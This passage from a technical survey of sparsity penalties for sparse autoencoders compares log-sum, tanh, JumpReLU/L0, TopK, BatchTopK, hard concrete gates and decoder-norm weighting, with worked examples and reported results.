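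Splitting an activation into two equal halves lowers the log(1 + f²) penalty if the activation is below √8, or about 2.83, and raises it if the activation is above that. For example, the penalty is 2.30 for one activation of 3 and 2.36 for two of 1.5. Hurley and Rickard also note that the logarithmic measure enforces sparsity outside some range but spreads out the energy of small components.

Candès and colleagues give a case in which L1 selects the wrong code. The directions are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 2), and the input is (1, 1). The second latent can reconstruct the input alone with an activation of 1, and the first and third can reconstruct it together with activations of 1/3 each. L1 is 1 for the single latent and 2/3 for the pair, so it selects the pair. The log-sum penalty selects the single latent if ε is below 1/3. L1 fails here because the second direction is shorter than the others.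 If all three had length one, L1 would be 1.41 for the single latent and 1.49 for the pair, so it would select the single latent. This is another reason to fix the length of decoder directions.

### The price of concavity: many local minima

Candès and colleagues minimised the log-sum penalty by solving a series of L1 problems. After each one, they gave every coefficient a new weight of 1/(|x| + ε), which is proportional to the penalty's slope at that coefficient's current value, so large coefficients got small weights in the next round. They tested this by recovering a signal of 512 numbers, 130 of them nonzero, from 256 random measurements. Plain L1 missed 15 of the nonzero numbers and wrongly made 141 zeros nonzero. One reweighting reduced these errors to 6 and 132, and a second recovered the signal perfectly.

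This method can end in a bad local minimum because a concave penalty can have many of them, and Candès and colleagues warn that a smaller ε makes this more likely. They recommend an ε slightly below the expected size of the nonzero coefficients and start from the L1 solution. *Phase transition in compressed sensing using log-sum penalty and adaptive smoothing* (2026) reports that the log-sum penalty allowed exact recovery in a wider range of cases than L1, but that its non-convexity made the recovery algorithm unstable. The paper therefore adjusts the smoothing as the algorithm runs.

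The earlier example with tanh(8f) had two local minima, one with the latent off and one with it on. With d such latents in perpendicular directions, each can be off or on independently of the others, so there are 2^d local minima, or 1,024 for ten latents.

*Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (Lu, Zhu et al., 2025) proves a related result for autoencoders that learn the scale of each decoder direction. The proof assumes as many latents as input dimensions (d), fixed perpendicular directions and a squared penalty on the learned scales. For any sparsity penalty that is symmetric about zero, and concave and non-decreasing in the size of the activation, the loss then has 2^d local minima for some inputs. L1 is in this class, so training with L1 already has this problem, and switching to a steeper penalty makes it worse.

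### Anthropic's tanh experiments

In February 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported on autoencoders with the penalty

$$\frac{A}{B}\tanh(Bf)$$

Shrinkage was suspected to be part of the reason the L1 autoencoders recovered less of the language model's loss than hoped. Near zero, the smooth penalty has slope A, like an L1 penalty with coefficient A. For strong activations, it levels off at A/B and no longer reduces them. In the notation used above, λ is A/B and c is B.

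The tanh autoencoders had better combinations of L0 and loss recovered than the L1 ones, often by a wide margin. The note gives no numbers, and Anthropic asked readers to treat such results like preliminary experiments a colleague shares at a lab meeting.

However, the latents were much harder to interpret. Anthropic traced this to a larger number of dense latents, the most frequent of which were active on over 10% of inputs. The researchers varied A and B over a wide range and tried several small architectural changes, but could not solve the problem and set the approach aside.

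Anthropic had no firm explanation for why dense latents appeared under the tanh penalty but not under L1. One idea was that L1 prevents them because it penalises strong activations. For example, a latent with an activation of 3 on half of all tokens adds an average of 1.5 to an L1 penalty but only 0.5 to a tanh(4f) penalty. However, Anthropic pointed out that in the simplest version of this theory, a strong enough tanh penalty should also eliminate dense latents, and it did not.

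One possible reason is that the slope of tanh(4f) at f = 3 (see the table) is so small that even a λ a thousand times larger would barely move the activation. This can only be part of the explanation, because Anthropic also varied B, and a smaller B makes the slope steeper for strong activations.

### Farrell's comparison

Farrell, in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, tested the fraction f/(f + ε) with ε = 0.2 on the residual stream of GPT2-small at layer 1. Farrell compared the result with an L1 autoencoder Joseph Bloom had released, using the same number of latents, batch size, learning rate and number of training steps, but removing the offset that Bloom's encoder subtracts from the input.

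Farrell's loss also included a penalty for dead latents, which applied to any latent estimated to be active on fewer than 1 in 100,000 tokens. Bloom's autoencoder used ghost gradients instead. The mean squared errors below are in units of 10⁻⁴.

| Autoencoder | L0 | Mean squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 11 | 3,777 |
| Fraction, λ = 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 19.34 | 7.0 | 79 |
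| Fraction, λ = 3.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 16.94 | 7.4 | 86 |
| Fraction, λ = 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.76 | 7.8 | 94 |
| Fraction, λ = 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 10.95 | 8.7 | 161 |
| Fraction, λ = 9 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.27 | 9.3 | 218 |

Three of the five autoencoders had a lower L0 and a lower error than the reference. The sparsest used 37% fewer active latents and had a 15% lower error. The new autoencoders also had a much higher L1, as one would expect if their activations had not shrunk.

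The table does not show how much of the gain comes from the shape of the penalty, because the term against dead latents also changed. When Farrell removed that term, many latents died and the error rose a lot. The table also includes only one L1 autoencoder, so it does not cover L1 at other values of λ. Farrell did find similar improvements at layers 2 and 9.

Some dense latents appeared here as well. The autoencoder with λ = 7 × 10⁻⁵ had seven latents that were active on more than 20% of tokens, while the reference had none. Several of the seven responded to a token's position in the text, and one to short prepositions such as "on" and "at". Farrell considered them reasonably interpretable but did not compare their interpretability in detail with that of the L1 autoencoder's latents.

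Farrell also tried tanh, which worked reasonably well but gave a worse combination of L0 and error than the fraction. Unlike in Anthropic's experiments, tanh did not produce dense latents. The two groups used different models and activations, so it is unclear whether tanh causes dense latents in general or only in some settings. The slope of the fraction falls more gradually than that of tanh, from 0.14 at f = 1 to 0.02 at f = 3, but Farrell's runs with the fraction still produced dense latents.

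Lowering ε from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced the error very slightly but required more training tokens. Farrell suggested starting with a larger ε and reducing it during training. This is similar to p-annealing, which lowers the exponent of an Lp penalty during training.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Lu and colleagues compared L1 with the penalty log(f + ε), which differs from the log-sum penalty only by a constant and a scale factor. They tuned each autoencoder to about the same reconstruction error as a common baseline, then counted its active latents. A latent counted as active if its activation exceeded a threshold set from the data. The data included activations from a Pythia language model and embeddings of Yelp reviews.

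| Data | Active latents, L1 | Error, L1 | Active latents, log | Error, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 19.1 | 10.4 | 18.5 | 9.84 |
| Fashion-MNIST images | 19.0 | 8.69 | 17.8 | 8.95 |
| Language-model activations | 38.2 | 46.2 | 58.2 | 45.1 |
| Text embeddings | 61.9 | 0.224 | 56.0 | 0.230 |

The logarithmic penalty reduced the number of active latents by 3% to 10% on three datasets, but the error rose slightly on two of them. On language-model activations, it used 52% more latents and lowered the error by 2%. A TopK autoencoder reached the same error of 45.1 with only 30 active latents.

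The researchers also used synthetic data for which they knew how many latents should be active. For three groups of points, each in a four-dimensional subspace, the L1 autoencoder used 10, 11 and 8 active latents and the logarithmic one used 8 for each. On curved surfaces of 5 to 10 dimensions, both used about three to six times the correct number. L1 and the logarithm were only baselines for the variational autoencoder that the paper proposed, which did better than both in these tests. Still, the results give little reason to expect a large gain from the logarithm on language models.

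Lp penalties can also produce dead latents. In *Aligned Training* (2026), autoencoders with 4,096 latents on Pythia 160M had at most about 73% of their latents alive when p-annealing was the only change to the standard method. Adding a method that keeps encoder and decoder directions aligned brought the share of dead latents close to zero at every sparsity level, so a steep penalty does not have to cause them.

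A different approach makes the penalty independent of the overall size of the activations. *Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) uses the Hoyer density, which for n activations is

$$\frac{\|f\|_1 / \|f\|_2 - 1}{\sqrt{n} - 1}$$

Here ‖f‖₂ is the square root of the sum of squared activations. The measure is 0 if only one activation is nonzero and 1 if all are equal. For four activations, (1, 1, 0, 0) and (10, 10, 0, 0) both score 0.41. Doubling every activation leaves the measure unchanged, so training cannot lower it by shrinking all of them together. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) subtracts a learned offset from each latent's activations, then computes the measure for each latent across many inputs, so that each latent responds strongly to a few inputs rather than weakly to many.

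Tanh penalties remain in use for transcoders, despite Anthropic's early difficulties. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library, applies one to cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from one layer and help predict the outputs of several. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses tanh with c = 4 for transcoders with a JumpReLU activation function. Both multiply each activation by the length of its decoder direction inside the tanh, for the same purpose as fixing that length at one. Both also add a separate term to discourage dead latents.

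## Penalising the count directly with learned thresholds

Smooth approximations change the penalty to give gradient descent a slope to follow. Training can also penalise the count of active features directly. The count is flat on any single input, but its average over many inputs changes smoothly as a threshold moves. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues used the slope of this average to train sparse autoencoders with an L0 penalty in *Jumping Ahead* (2024).

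### The JumpReLU autoencoder

The encoder first computes a pre-activation π for each latent, which is the output of its linear map before the activation function. A JumpReLU then sets pre-activations below a threshold θ to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Each latent learns its own positive threshold:

$$\pi(x) = W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad f_i(x) = \pi_i(x)\,H\big(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i\big)$$

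H is the step function, which is 1 for positive numbers and 0 for negative ones.

The same step function counts the active latents, so the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} H\big(\pi_i(x) - \theta_i\big)$$

Unlike L1, this penalty doesn't shrink active latents, and training can't lower it by scaling activations down and decoder directions up. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still fixed the length of the decoder directions in their experiments. They later found that dropping this constraint didn't change the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction, but they did not fully explore its other effects.

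The gated autoencoder also amounts to a JumpReLU, but it trains its gates with an L1 penalty and an auxiliary reconstruction term. Training with the L0 penalty requires neither, so the decoder runs only once per training step. *Gemma Scope* (2024), an open collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses the JumpReLU architecture with the L0 penalty.

### Why only the average has a gradient

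On a single input, the count is piecewise constant in the threshold θ, just as it was in the encoder biases of the colour example. The reconstruction error is also piecewise constant in θ, because θ appears in the loss only inside step functions. For example, raising a threshold from 0.4 to 0.41 changes neither the count nor the error if the pre-activation is 0.2 or 0.6.

In a large dataset, however, some inputs have pre-activations between 0.40 and 0.41, and raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.41 switches the latent off for these inputs. Let p be the probability density of the latent's pre-activation. If p(0.4) = 0.1, about 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1% of inputs lie in this gap, so the average count falls by about 0.001. Dividing by the 0.01 change in the threshold gives a slope of −0.1, which is −p(θ) at θ = 0.4.

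The same reasoning works for any quantity g(x) that enters the loss only when the latent is active. Raising the threshold by a small amount δ removes a share p(θ)δ of the inputs from the average, and each of them takes its value of g with it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues prove the general rule:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x)\,H(\pi(x) - \theta)\big] = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[g(x) \mid \pi(x) = \theta\big]\;p(\theta)$$

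Setting g = λ gives the slope of the penalty, −λp(θ). For the reconstruction error, g is the change in squared error that the latent causes by being active. Combining the two gives the gradient of the expected loss:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial\theta_i} = \Big(\mathbb{E}\big[I_i(x) \mid \pi_i(x) = \theta_i\big] - \lambda\Big)\,p_i(\theta_i)$$

$$I_i(x) = 2\,\theta_i\,d_i\cdot(x - \hat{x})$$

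The first factor compares two effects of switching off a latent that is exactly at its threshold. The expectation of I is the average rise in squared error, and λ is the resulting reduction in the penalty. The second factor, p(θ), measures how many inputs a small change in the threshold affects. If no pre-activations lie near the threshold, the gradient is zero regardless of λ.

At the threshold, x̂ has two possible values, one with the latent off and one with it on. The formula for I uses the convention H(0) = 1/2, which adds the latent to x̂ at half strength. This makes I exactly the difference between the squared errors with the latent off and on.

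### A worked case

Suppose θ = 0.4 and a decoder direction d has length one. If the residual x − x̂ has an average projection of 0.3 on d for inputs exactly at the threshold, then I = 2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.24.

We can check this by computing the squared error along d with the latent off and on, assuming for simplicity that all these inputs have the same projection. Since x̂ includes half of the latent's activation, or 0.2, the residual without the latent has a projection of 0.5. The error is 0.25 with the latent off and (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 with it on, a difference of 0.24.

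With λ = 0.1, keeping the latent on reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. The gradient is (0.24 − 0.1) × p(0.4), which is positive, so gradient descent lowers the threshold and the latent activates on more inputs. With λ = 0.5, the gradient is (0.24 − 0.5) × p(0.4), which is negative, so the threshold rises. The density p(0.4) affects the size of the gradient but not its sign.

The threshold stops moving when the average of I at the threshold equals λ. In the simplest case, a single latent reconstructs an input of size a along d, and its pre-activation is also a. Switching the latent off at the threshold then raises the error from 0 to θ², so the threshold settles at √λ, the cutoff of the hard-thresholding rule for an L0 penalty. In a full autoencoder, other latents may explain part of the same input, so I and the final threshold can differ between latents even though all share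 the same λ.

### Estimating the gradient from a batch

Training sees a batch of inputs at a time, and practically none of them has a pre-activation exactly equal to θ. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore use the inputs whose pre-activations fall in a window of width ε around the threshold. The estimate for a batch of N inputs is

$$\frac{1}{N\varepsilon}\sum_{\alpha=1}^{N}\big(I_i(x_\alpha) - \lambda\big)\,K\!\left(\frac{\pi_i(x_\alpha) - \theta_i}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

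K is a kernel, a function that weights each input according to its distance from the threshold. They used a rectangle, which is 1 within ε/2 of the threshold and 0 elsewhere. Statisticians call this kind of estimate a kernel density estimate.

A straight-through estimator lets ordinary training software compute this sum. The forward pass uses the true step, so inactive latents output exactly zero. Inside the window, the backward pass uses −1/ε as the step's derivative with respect to θ and −θ/ε as the JumpReLU's. Outside the window, it uses 0 for both. The chain rule then gives the formula above. Averaged over a batch, the resulting gradients estimate the true gradient of the expected loss.

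In the worked case, the latent is fully off for an input just below the threshold, and the residual projection of 0.5 gives I = 0.4. Just above the threshold, the latent is fully on, the residual projection is 0.1, and I = 0.08. If the window contains equal numbers of each input, the average is 0.24, as it should be.

If ε is small, the window contains few inputs, so the estimate varies a lot between batches. Increasing ε reduces this noise but can bias the estimate, because the window then includes inputs far from the threshold, where the density and the value of I may be different.

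An example shows the size of these effects. Suppose a latent has a threshold of 0.4, and its pre-activation has a density of 0.1 there that falls by a factor of e (about 2.7) with each further increase of 0.1. The latent is therefore active on 1% of inputs. The table shows how well one batch of 4,096 inputs, the batch size in *Jumping Ahead*, estimates the density at the threshold.

| Window ε | Expected inputs in the window | Typical random error | Systematic error |
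|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | 156% | below 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 43 | 15% | +4% |
| 0.4 | 297 | 6% | +81% |

With ε = 0.001, about two batches in three contain no input in the window, so the threshold gets no gradient from them. Rajamanoharan and colleagues still found that 0.001 worked well across models and layers, after scaling the activation vectors to a mean squared length of one. This is probably because they trained on 8 billion tokens, or about 2 million batches, and noise in the gradient largely averages out over that many small updates while bias does not.

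Triangular, Gaussian and Epanechnikov kernels for the window gave similar trade-offs between sparsity and reconstruction on Gemma 2 9B. An earlier method called ProLU also learned a threshold with a straight-through estimator, but with different substitute derivatives. ProLU had a worse trade-off than TopK in the comparison by Gao and colleagues.

The implementation trains log θ so that θ stays positive. A threshold below ε/2 would put some negative pre-activations inside the window, so the code applies a ReLU before the JumpReLU. This does not change the output, because the JumpReLU sets negative values to zero anyway.

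### What the L0 term trains

In this version, the L0 term trains only the thresholds θ. The step function has a substitute derivative with respect to θ, but its derivative with respect to the pre-activation remains zero, so the penalty sends no gradient to the encoder weights, the encoder biases or the decoder. These parameters are trained only to reduce the reconstruction error, and the thresholds control how many latents are active.

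An L1 penalty changes the encoder and, according to the evidence on gated autoencoders, also worsens the decoder directions. The L0 term affects both only indirectly, through the thresholds, which determine which latents are active on an input. Only active latents get a reconstruction gradient for their encoder and decoder weights.

A latent may die if its threshold is more than ε/2 above all its pre-activations, because neither the threshold nor the encoder weights then get a gradient from that latent. Rajamanoharan and colleagues start every threshold at 0.001 and found few dead latents, even without resetting them or adding a loss term to revive them. They defined a dead latent as one that is active on fewer than 1 in 10 million tokens.

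### Anthropic's January 2025 loss

In January 2025, Anthropic described a training setup that keeps the JumpReLU and the straight-through estimator but changes the penalty and the path of the gradients. For an autoencoder, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda_S\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,f_i\,\|d_i\|_2\big) + \lambda_P\sum_i \text{ReLU}(\theta_i - f_i)\,\|d_i\|_2$$

| Constant | Value | Role |
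|---|---|---|
| c | 4 | How quickly the tanh penalty levels off |
| ε | 2 | Width of the window for substitute gradients |
| λ_S | Around 10; also 20 as a default | Final strength of the sparsity penalty, which rises linearly from 0 during training |
| λ_P | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | Strength of the loss for inactive latents |
| log θ | 0.1 at the start | Initial threshold, θ ≈ 1.1 |

The first sum is the tanh penalty from the previous section, applied to activations that are either zero or above a threshold. If the decoder direction has length one and the threshold has its initial value of 1.1, an active latent adds at least tanh(4.4), or 0.9997. The penalty is then almost exactly equal to the number of active latents.

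The tanh penalty's gradient is less close to that of a count. The chain rule multiplies the substitute derivative by the slope of tanh(4f), which is 4 when the latent is off and about 0.002 when it is just above the threshold. Nearly all of the pressure to raise the threshold therefore comes from inputs just below it. If equally many inputs lie on each side, this pressure is about 2.2 times as strong as it should be, given the true jump in the penalty. A smaller λ cannot fully correct this, because the factor is larger for latents with higher thresholds. The reconstruction term has no such error, because the squared error is quadratic and the average of its slopes on the two sides gives the jump exactly.

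Anthropic also lets the substitute gradients reach all parameters, whereas Rajamanoharan and colleagues let them reach only the thresholds. Raising a latent's pre-activation has the same effect on whether it turns on as lowering its threshold by the same amount. If a latent is just below its threshold on an input where it would reduce the error, the substitute gradients can therefore train the encoder to raise its pre-activation on similar inputs. The penalty can likewise train the encoder to lower the pre-activation on inputs where the latent reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty.

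The published equations leave some doubt about how this works. The derivative they give for the pre-activation is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it, with no window around the threshold. Taken literally, this would give the encoder no gradient from pre-activations just below the threshold. Anyone reimplementing the method has to choose between the description and the equation.

The second sum, which Anthropic calls the pre-act loss, applies to latents that do not fire. It grows with the distance between the threshold and the activation, so it gives these latents a gradient even when their pre-activations are far outside the window. The printed formula uses the activation, which is zero for an inactive latent, so its gradient lowers the threshold and shortens the decoder direction but does not raise the pre-activation. Given the loss's name, the formula may be meant to use the pre-activation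 instead, in which case the gradient would also raise it.

The term's coefficient has to be very small because most latents are inactive on most inputs. A latent that is active on 1 token in 10,000 gets this gradient on the other 9,999. With 100,000 latents at the initial threshold and decoder directions of length one, the term adds about 0.33 to the loss in total. A single active latent adds 20 at the default λ_S. Anthropic found the term extremely helpful in reducing dead latents.

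To address the same problem, Anthropic sets the encoder biases so that roughly 10,000 latents are active on each input at the start of training. The latents are therefore in use from the start, and they activate on fewer inputs as the penalty grows.

Anthropic's window of 2 can't be compared directly with Rajamanoharan and colleagues' 0.001 because the two setups scale their data differently. Anthropic scales activation vectors with n entries to an average length of √n. For n = 4,096 the average length is 64, so a window of 2 corresponds to about 0.03 for vectors of length one. This is about 30 times as wide as Rajamanoharan and colleagues' window, although the comparison is only approximate because the lengths of Anthropic's decoder directions can change. At the initial threshold, Anthropic's window runs from 0.1 to 2.1, so it covers nearly every positive pre-activation below the threshold.

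Anthropic says it did not extensively test all of these decisions separately. The setup worked for one group, but this does not show whether tanh is better than a plain L0 penalty here, whether the encoder benefits from the extra gradients, or whether the dense latents of the 2024 tanh experiments came back. The plain L0 penalty has a similar problem with dense latents, since Rajamanoharan and colleagues found more latents active on over 10% of tokens in JumpReLU autoencoders than in gated ones.

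### Fixed budgets with TopK and BatchTopK

A penalty increases the loss for each active latent and lets training determine how many stay active, whereas a constraint fixes the number in advance. The TopK autoencoder, which Gao and colleagues adopted from Makhzani and Frey's 2013 work, fixes it at k for every input. It has no penalty and so no λ to tune, and training adjusts the parameters only to improve reconstruction, much as it does in a JumpReLU autoencoder.

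Keeping the k largest pre-activations makes sense if the decoder directions are perpendicular and have length one. Removing a latent with the correct activation a then adds a² to the squared error, so dropping the smallest activations increases the error least. When the directions are not perpendicular, this choice may not be the best.

A fixed k doesn't allow for some inputs containing more than others. Gao and colleagues say that using exactly k latents on every token is probably suboptimal, and they would prefer to constrain the average. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) do this in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* by keeping the n × k largest activations in a batch of n inputs, so one input can use more than k latents and another fewer.

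The table shows the difference for a batch of two inputs, with four latents and k = 2, assuming that the directions are perpendicular and the pre-activations equal the correct activations.

| | Input A | Input B | Squared error, both inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations | 3, 2, 0.8, 0.1 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.2, 0.05 | |
| Kept by TopK | 3, 2 | 0.9, 0.3 | 0.69 |
| Kept by BatchTopK | 3, 2, 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.14 |

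Both methods use four activations in total. TopK has to keep 0.3 on input B and drop 0.8 on input A, while BatchTopK can keep the larger activation and drop the smaller one. An L0 penalty with λ = 0.25 would select the same four activations as BatchTopK, since the penalty's cutoff is √0.25 = 0.5.

Bussmann and colleagues found that the number of active latents in trained BatchTopK autoencoders varies widely, from one on some tokens to more than 80 on others. Many of the tokens with very few active latents were beginning-of-text markers, which carry little information. BatchTopK also reconstructed activations better than TopK at the same average L0 on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B.

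### From a batch to a threshold

BatchTopK makes the code for one input depend on the other inputs in the batch. If input A shared its batch with an input whose pre-activations were 5, 4, 2.5 and 2.2, the four largest values would be 5, 4, 3 and 2.5, so input A would keep only one latent instead of three. This is a problem after training, when a researcher may want to analyse a single sentence and get the same result every time.

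Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the batch rule with a fixed threshold at inference. They record the smallest activation that survives in each of a number of batches and average these values:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\big[\min\{z_{i,j}(X) \mid z_{i,j}(X) > 0\}\big]$$

Here z_{i,j}(X) is the activation of latent j on input i in batch X. Once θ is set, every latent is active when its pre-activation exceeds θ, so the model is a JumpReLU autoencoder in which all latents share one threshold. Its average L0 is no longer exactly k and can change if the new text differs from the training text. The conversion should be fairly accurate for batches with thousands of inputs, because the cutoff varies much less between such batches than in the two-input example.

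The same conversion can go wrong for an ordinary TopK autoencoder. Gao and colleagues replaced TopK with a fixed threshold after training. The threshold worked as well as TopK when it left fewer active latents on average than the k used in training, but worse when it left more. Increasing k at test time reduced the error only until k was slightly above its training value, after which the error became much worse. They describe this as a kind of overfitting to k.

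To fix this, they trained with two values of k at once, adding the reconstruction error at k to one eighth of the error at 4k. This nearly removed the difference between a fixed threshold and a fixed count, but made reconstruction slightly worse at k.

### What a constraint gains and gives up

JumpReLU and TopK are more closely related than their training methods suggest. *AbsTopK* (2025) shows that ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK are each the proximal operator of a different sparsity term, meaning that each finds the code that best balances closeness to the pre-activations against that term. The term is an L1 penalty for ReLU and a penalty on the number of active latents for JumpReLU. For TopK, it is zero for up to k active latents and infinite for more. The penalty and the constraint can therefore select the same code on a given input, but they respond differently when the input changes.

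The main practical advantage of a constraint is that researchers can set L0 directly. With a JumpReLU, they have to try several values of λ to reach a given L0, and the right values differ between models. To match targets of 16, 32 and 64 active latents, Bussmann and colleagues used coefficients of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, but 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma 2 2B. For this reason, *Jumping Ahead* could compare methods only at approximately equal sparsity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) uses BatchTopK for most of its toy experiments because L0 can be controlled directly.

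A constraint also avoids the window ε and the initial threshold that a JumpReLU needs. But TopK has to partly sort the pre-activations, whereas a JumpReLU treats each latent separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues used an approximate sort for their TopK comparisons, which was much faster and gave similar results. TopK and BatchTopK also usually need the auxiliary loss against dead latents that Gao and colleagues used, typically with 512 dead latents and a weight of 1/32.

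More fundamentally, a fixed budget cannot adjust the total number of active latents to the data. Under an L0 penalty, a latent stays on if it reduces the error by more than λ, so simpler text leads to a lower average L0. BatchTopK can use fewer latents on simple inputs and more on complex ones within a batch, but the total is always the same. It also applies the same cutoff to every latent in a batch, while JumpReLU can learn a higher threshold for latents with noisier pre-activations.

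Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tried a compromise, which replaces the L0 term with a penalty on the distance from a target:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{\|f(x)\|_0}{L_0^{\text{target}}} - 1\right)^2$$

If too few latents are active, this term pushes the thresholds down instead of up. With λ = 1, autoencoders trained on Gemma 2 9B ended close to their targets, with about the same trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as under the ordinary L0 penalty. The formula applies to each input separately, so it also discourages variation in the count between inputs. With a target of 100, two inputs with 50 and 150 active latents have the right average, but each adds 0.25λ to the loss.

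An L0 target in the loss is less strict than a fixed budget. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with this kind of loss and a target of 256, while adding noise to the pre-activations. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203, because the noise pushed pre-activations below their thresholds faster than the loss could lower the thresholds. TopK and BatchTopK kept their set sparsity under noise because they enforce it by construction.

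Recent proposals keep a budget but let it depend on the input. Yao, Zhang and Du (2025) adjust the budget to the input's complexity in *AdaptiveK*, and Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) select k dynamically in *SoftSAE*. Both groups criticise TopK for fixing the number of active latents, a problem that BatchTopK and the L0 penalty also address.

### Random gates

The JumpReLU derivation works because pre-activations vary between inputs, so the step function becomes smooth when averaged over inputs. An older method, from *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L0 Regularization* (Louizos, Welling and Kingma, 2017), creates variation artificially by multiplying each network weight by a random gate. It penalises the probability that the gate is not zero.

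To sample a gate, the method draws a number u uniformly between 0 and 1 and computes

$$s = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{u}{1-u} + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right), \qquad z = \min\big(1, \max(0,\; s(\zeta - \gamma) + \gamma)\big)$$

The sigmoid keeps s strictly between 0 and 1, so s alone cannot switch a weight off completely. The second formula stretches s to a slightly wider interval, from γ to ζ, then clips the result to between 0 and 1. The resulting gate z, which follows the hard concrete distribution, can be exactly 0 or exactly 1. The learned parameter α controls how often the gate is open, and the temperature β controls how often it takes intermediate values.

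The expected L0 is the sum over all gates of

$$P(z \neq 0) = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\log\alpha - \beta\log\frac{-\gamma}{\zeta}\right)$$

The probability that a gate is nonzero has a nonzero slope in log α everywhere, so gradient descent can close the gate gradually by lowering log α, without a window or a substitute derivative for the count. *Controlled Sparsity via Constrained Optimization* (2022) uses γ = −0.1, ζ = 1.1 and β = 2/3. With these values, a gate with log α = 0 is nonzero 83% of the time, and one with log α = −3 about 20% of the time.

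To apply this method to latents instead of weights, the encoder would have to compute a new α for every latent on every input. A weight can have one value of α for the whole dataset, but a latent should be active on some inputs and inactive on others.

The method has not outperformed a fixed budget when applied to weights. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compared hard concrete gates with TopK on the weights of a small language model, and the gates gave a slightly higher loss at every sparsity level. Under strong regularisation, the network often switched off all its weights and stopped learning, so the researchers had to turn off the penalty below a minimum sparsity loss. A budget prevents this failure because it always leaves some weights active. This is only indirect evidence about latents, because it concerns weights on a toy task.

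*Probabilistic TopK Sparse Autoencoder for Interpreting the Activations of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds random gates to a TopK autoencoder, sampled from the unstretched binary concrete distribution. The sampling is meant to give dead latents more gradient. On GPT-2 and Qwen3, it kept more latents alive and improved the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction when few latents were active. TopK still sets the number of active latents, so the gates don't estimate an L0 penalty.

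*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) trains autoencoders whose activations can only be 0 or 1, and uses Gumbel-Softmax, a related way of taking gradients through random choices, to improve reconstruction. Training could become unstable when these gradients passed through TopK. It was reliably stable with GroupMax, which divides the latents into k groups and keeps the largest in each. Like TopK, GroupMax fixes the number of active latents at k, but it can't activate two latents from the same group on one input.

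## Weighting the penalty across latents

The penalties described so far apply the same λ to every latent. Under L1, this treats latents equally only if their activations are on a common scale. The autoencoder doesn't guarantee a common scale, so training can lower the L1 penalty just by shrinking activations and lengthening decoder directions.

### Decoder norms

The usual way to close this loophole is to fix the length of every decoder direction at one. In April 2024, Anthropic dropped this constraint and put the length into the penalty instead:

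$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|_2$$

The product f‖d‖ is the length of the vector the latent adds to the reconstruction, so rescaling does not change it. The table shows three ways for a latent to add a vector of length 2.

| Activation | Length of decoder direction | L1 penalty | Norm-weighted penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 100 | 0.02 | 2 |

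The constraint allows only the first row, while weighting the penalty allows all three rows and gives them the same penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues therefore call the weighted version the reparameterisation-invariant L1 penalty.

Both repairs have the same lowest possible loss, because any autoencoder trained with the weight can be converted to one with decoder directions of length one. Anthropic does this after training by multiplying each latent's encoder weights and bias by ‖d‖ and dividing its decoder direction by ‖d‖. The outputs stay the same because a ReLU scales with its input. A JumpReLU's threshold must also be multiplied by ‖d‖. Neither repair prevents shrinkage, since the penalty still shortens the vector that each active latent adds.

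Training works differently under the constraint and the weight. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 3 models, uses the constraint. Its training procedure removes the part of the gradient that points along each decoder direction, then rescales the direction to length one after every update. With the weight, the length is trained too, so the penalty can shorten a decoder direction as well as lower the activation.

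Anthropic believed that the norm weighting was its most important change since *Towards Monosemanticity*. Fewer than 1% of its latents were dead at the end of training, without resampling or ghost gradients. However, it had also changed the initialisation and other settings, and did not test each change separately. Rajamanoharan and colleagues made a more specific comparison. Their gated autoencoders needed periodic resampling of dead latents with a plain L1 penalty on the gates, but not with the norm-weighted one. The choice of weighting matters less under an L0 penalty because the loophole does not exist there.

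### Crosscoders

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on the joined activations of several sites, which can be layers of one model or different models. Each latent has a single activation f but a separate decoder direction for each site s. Norm weighting then becomes a sum over sites:

$$\lambda\sum_i f_i \sum_s \|d_i^{\,s}\|_2$$

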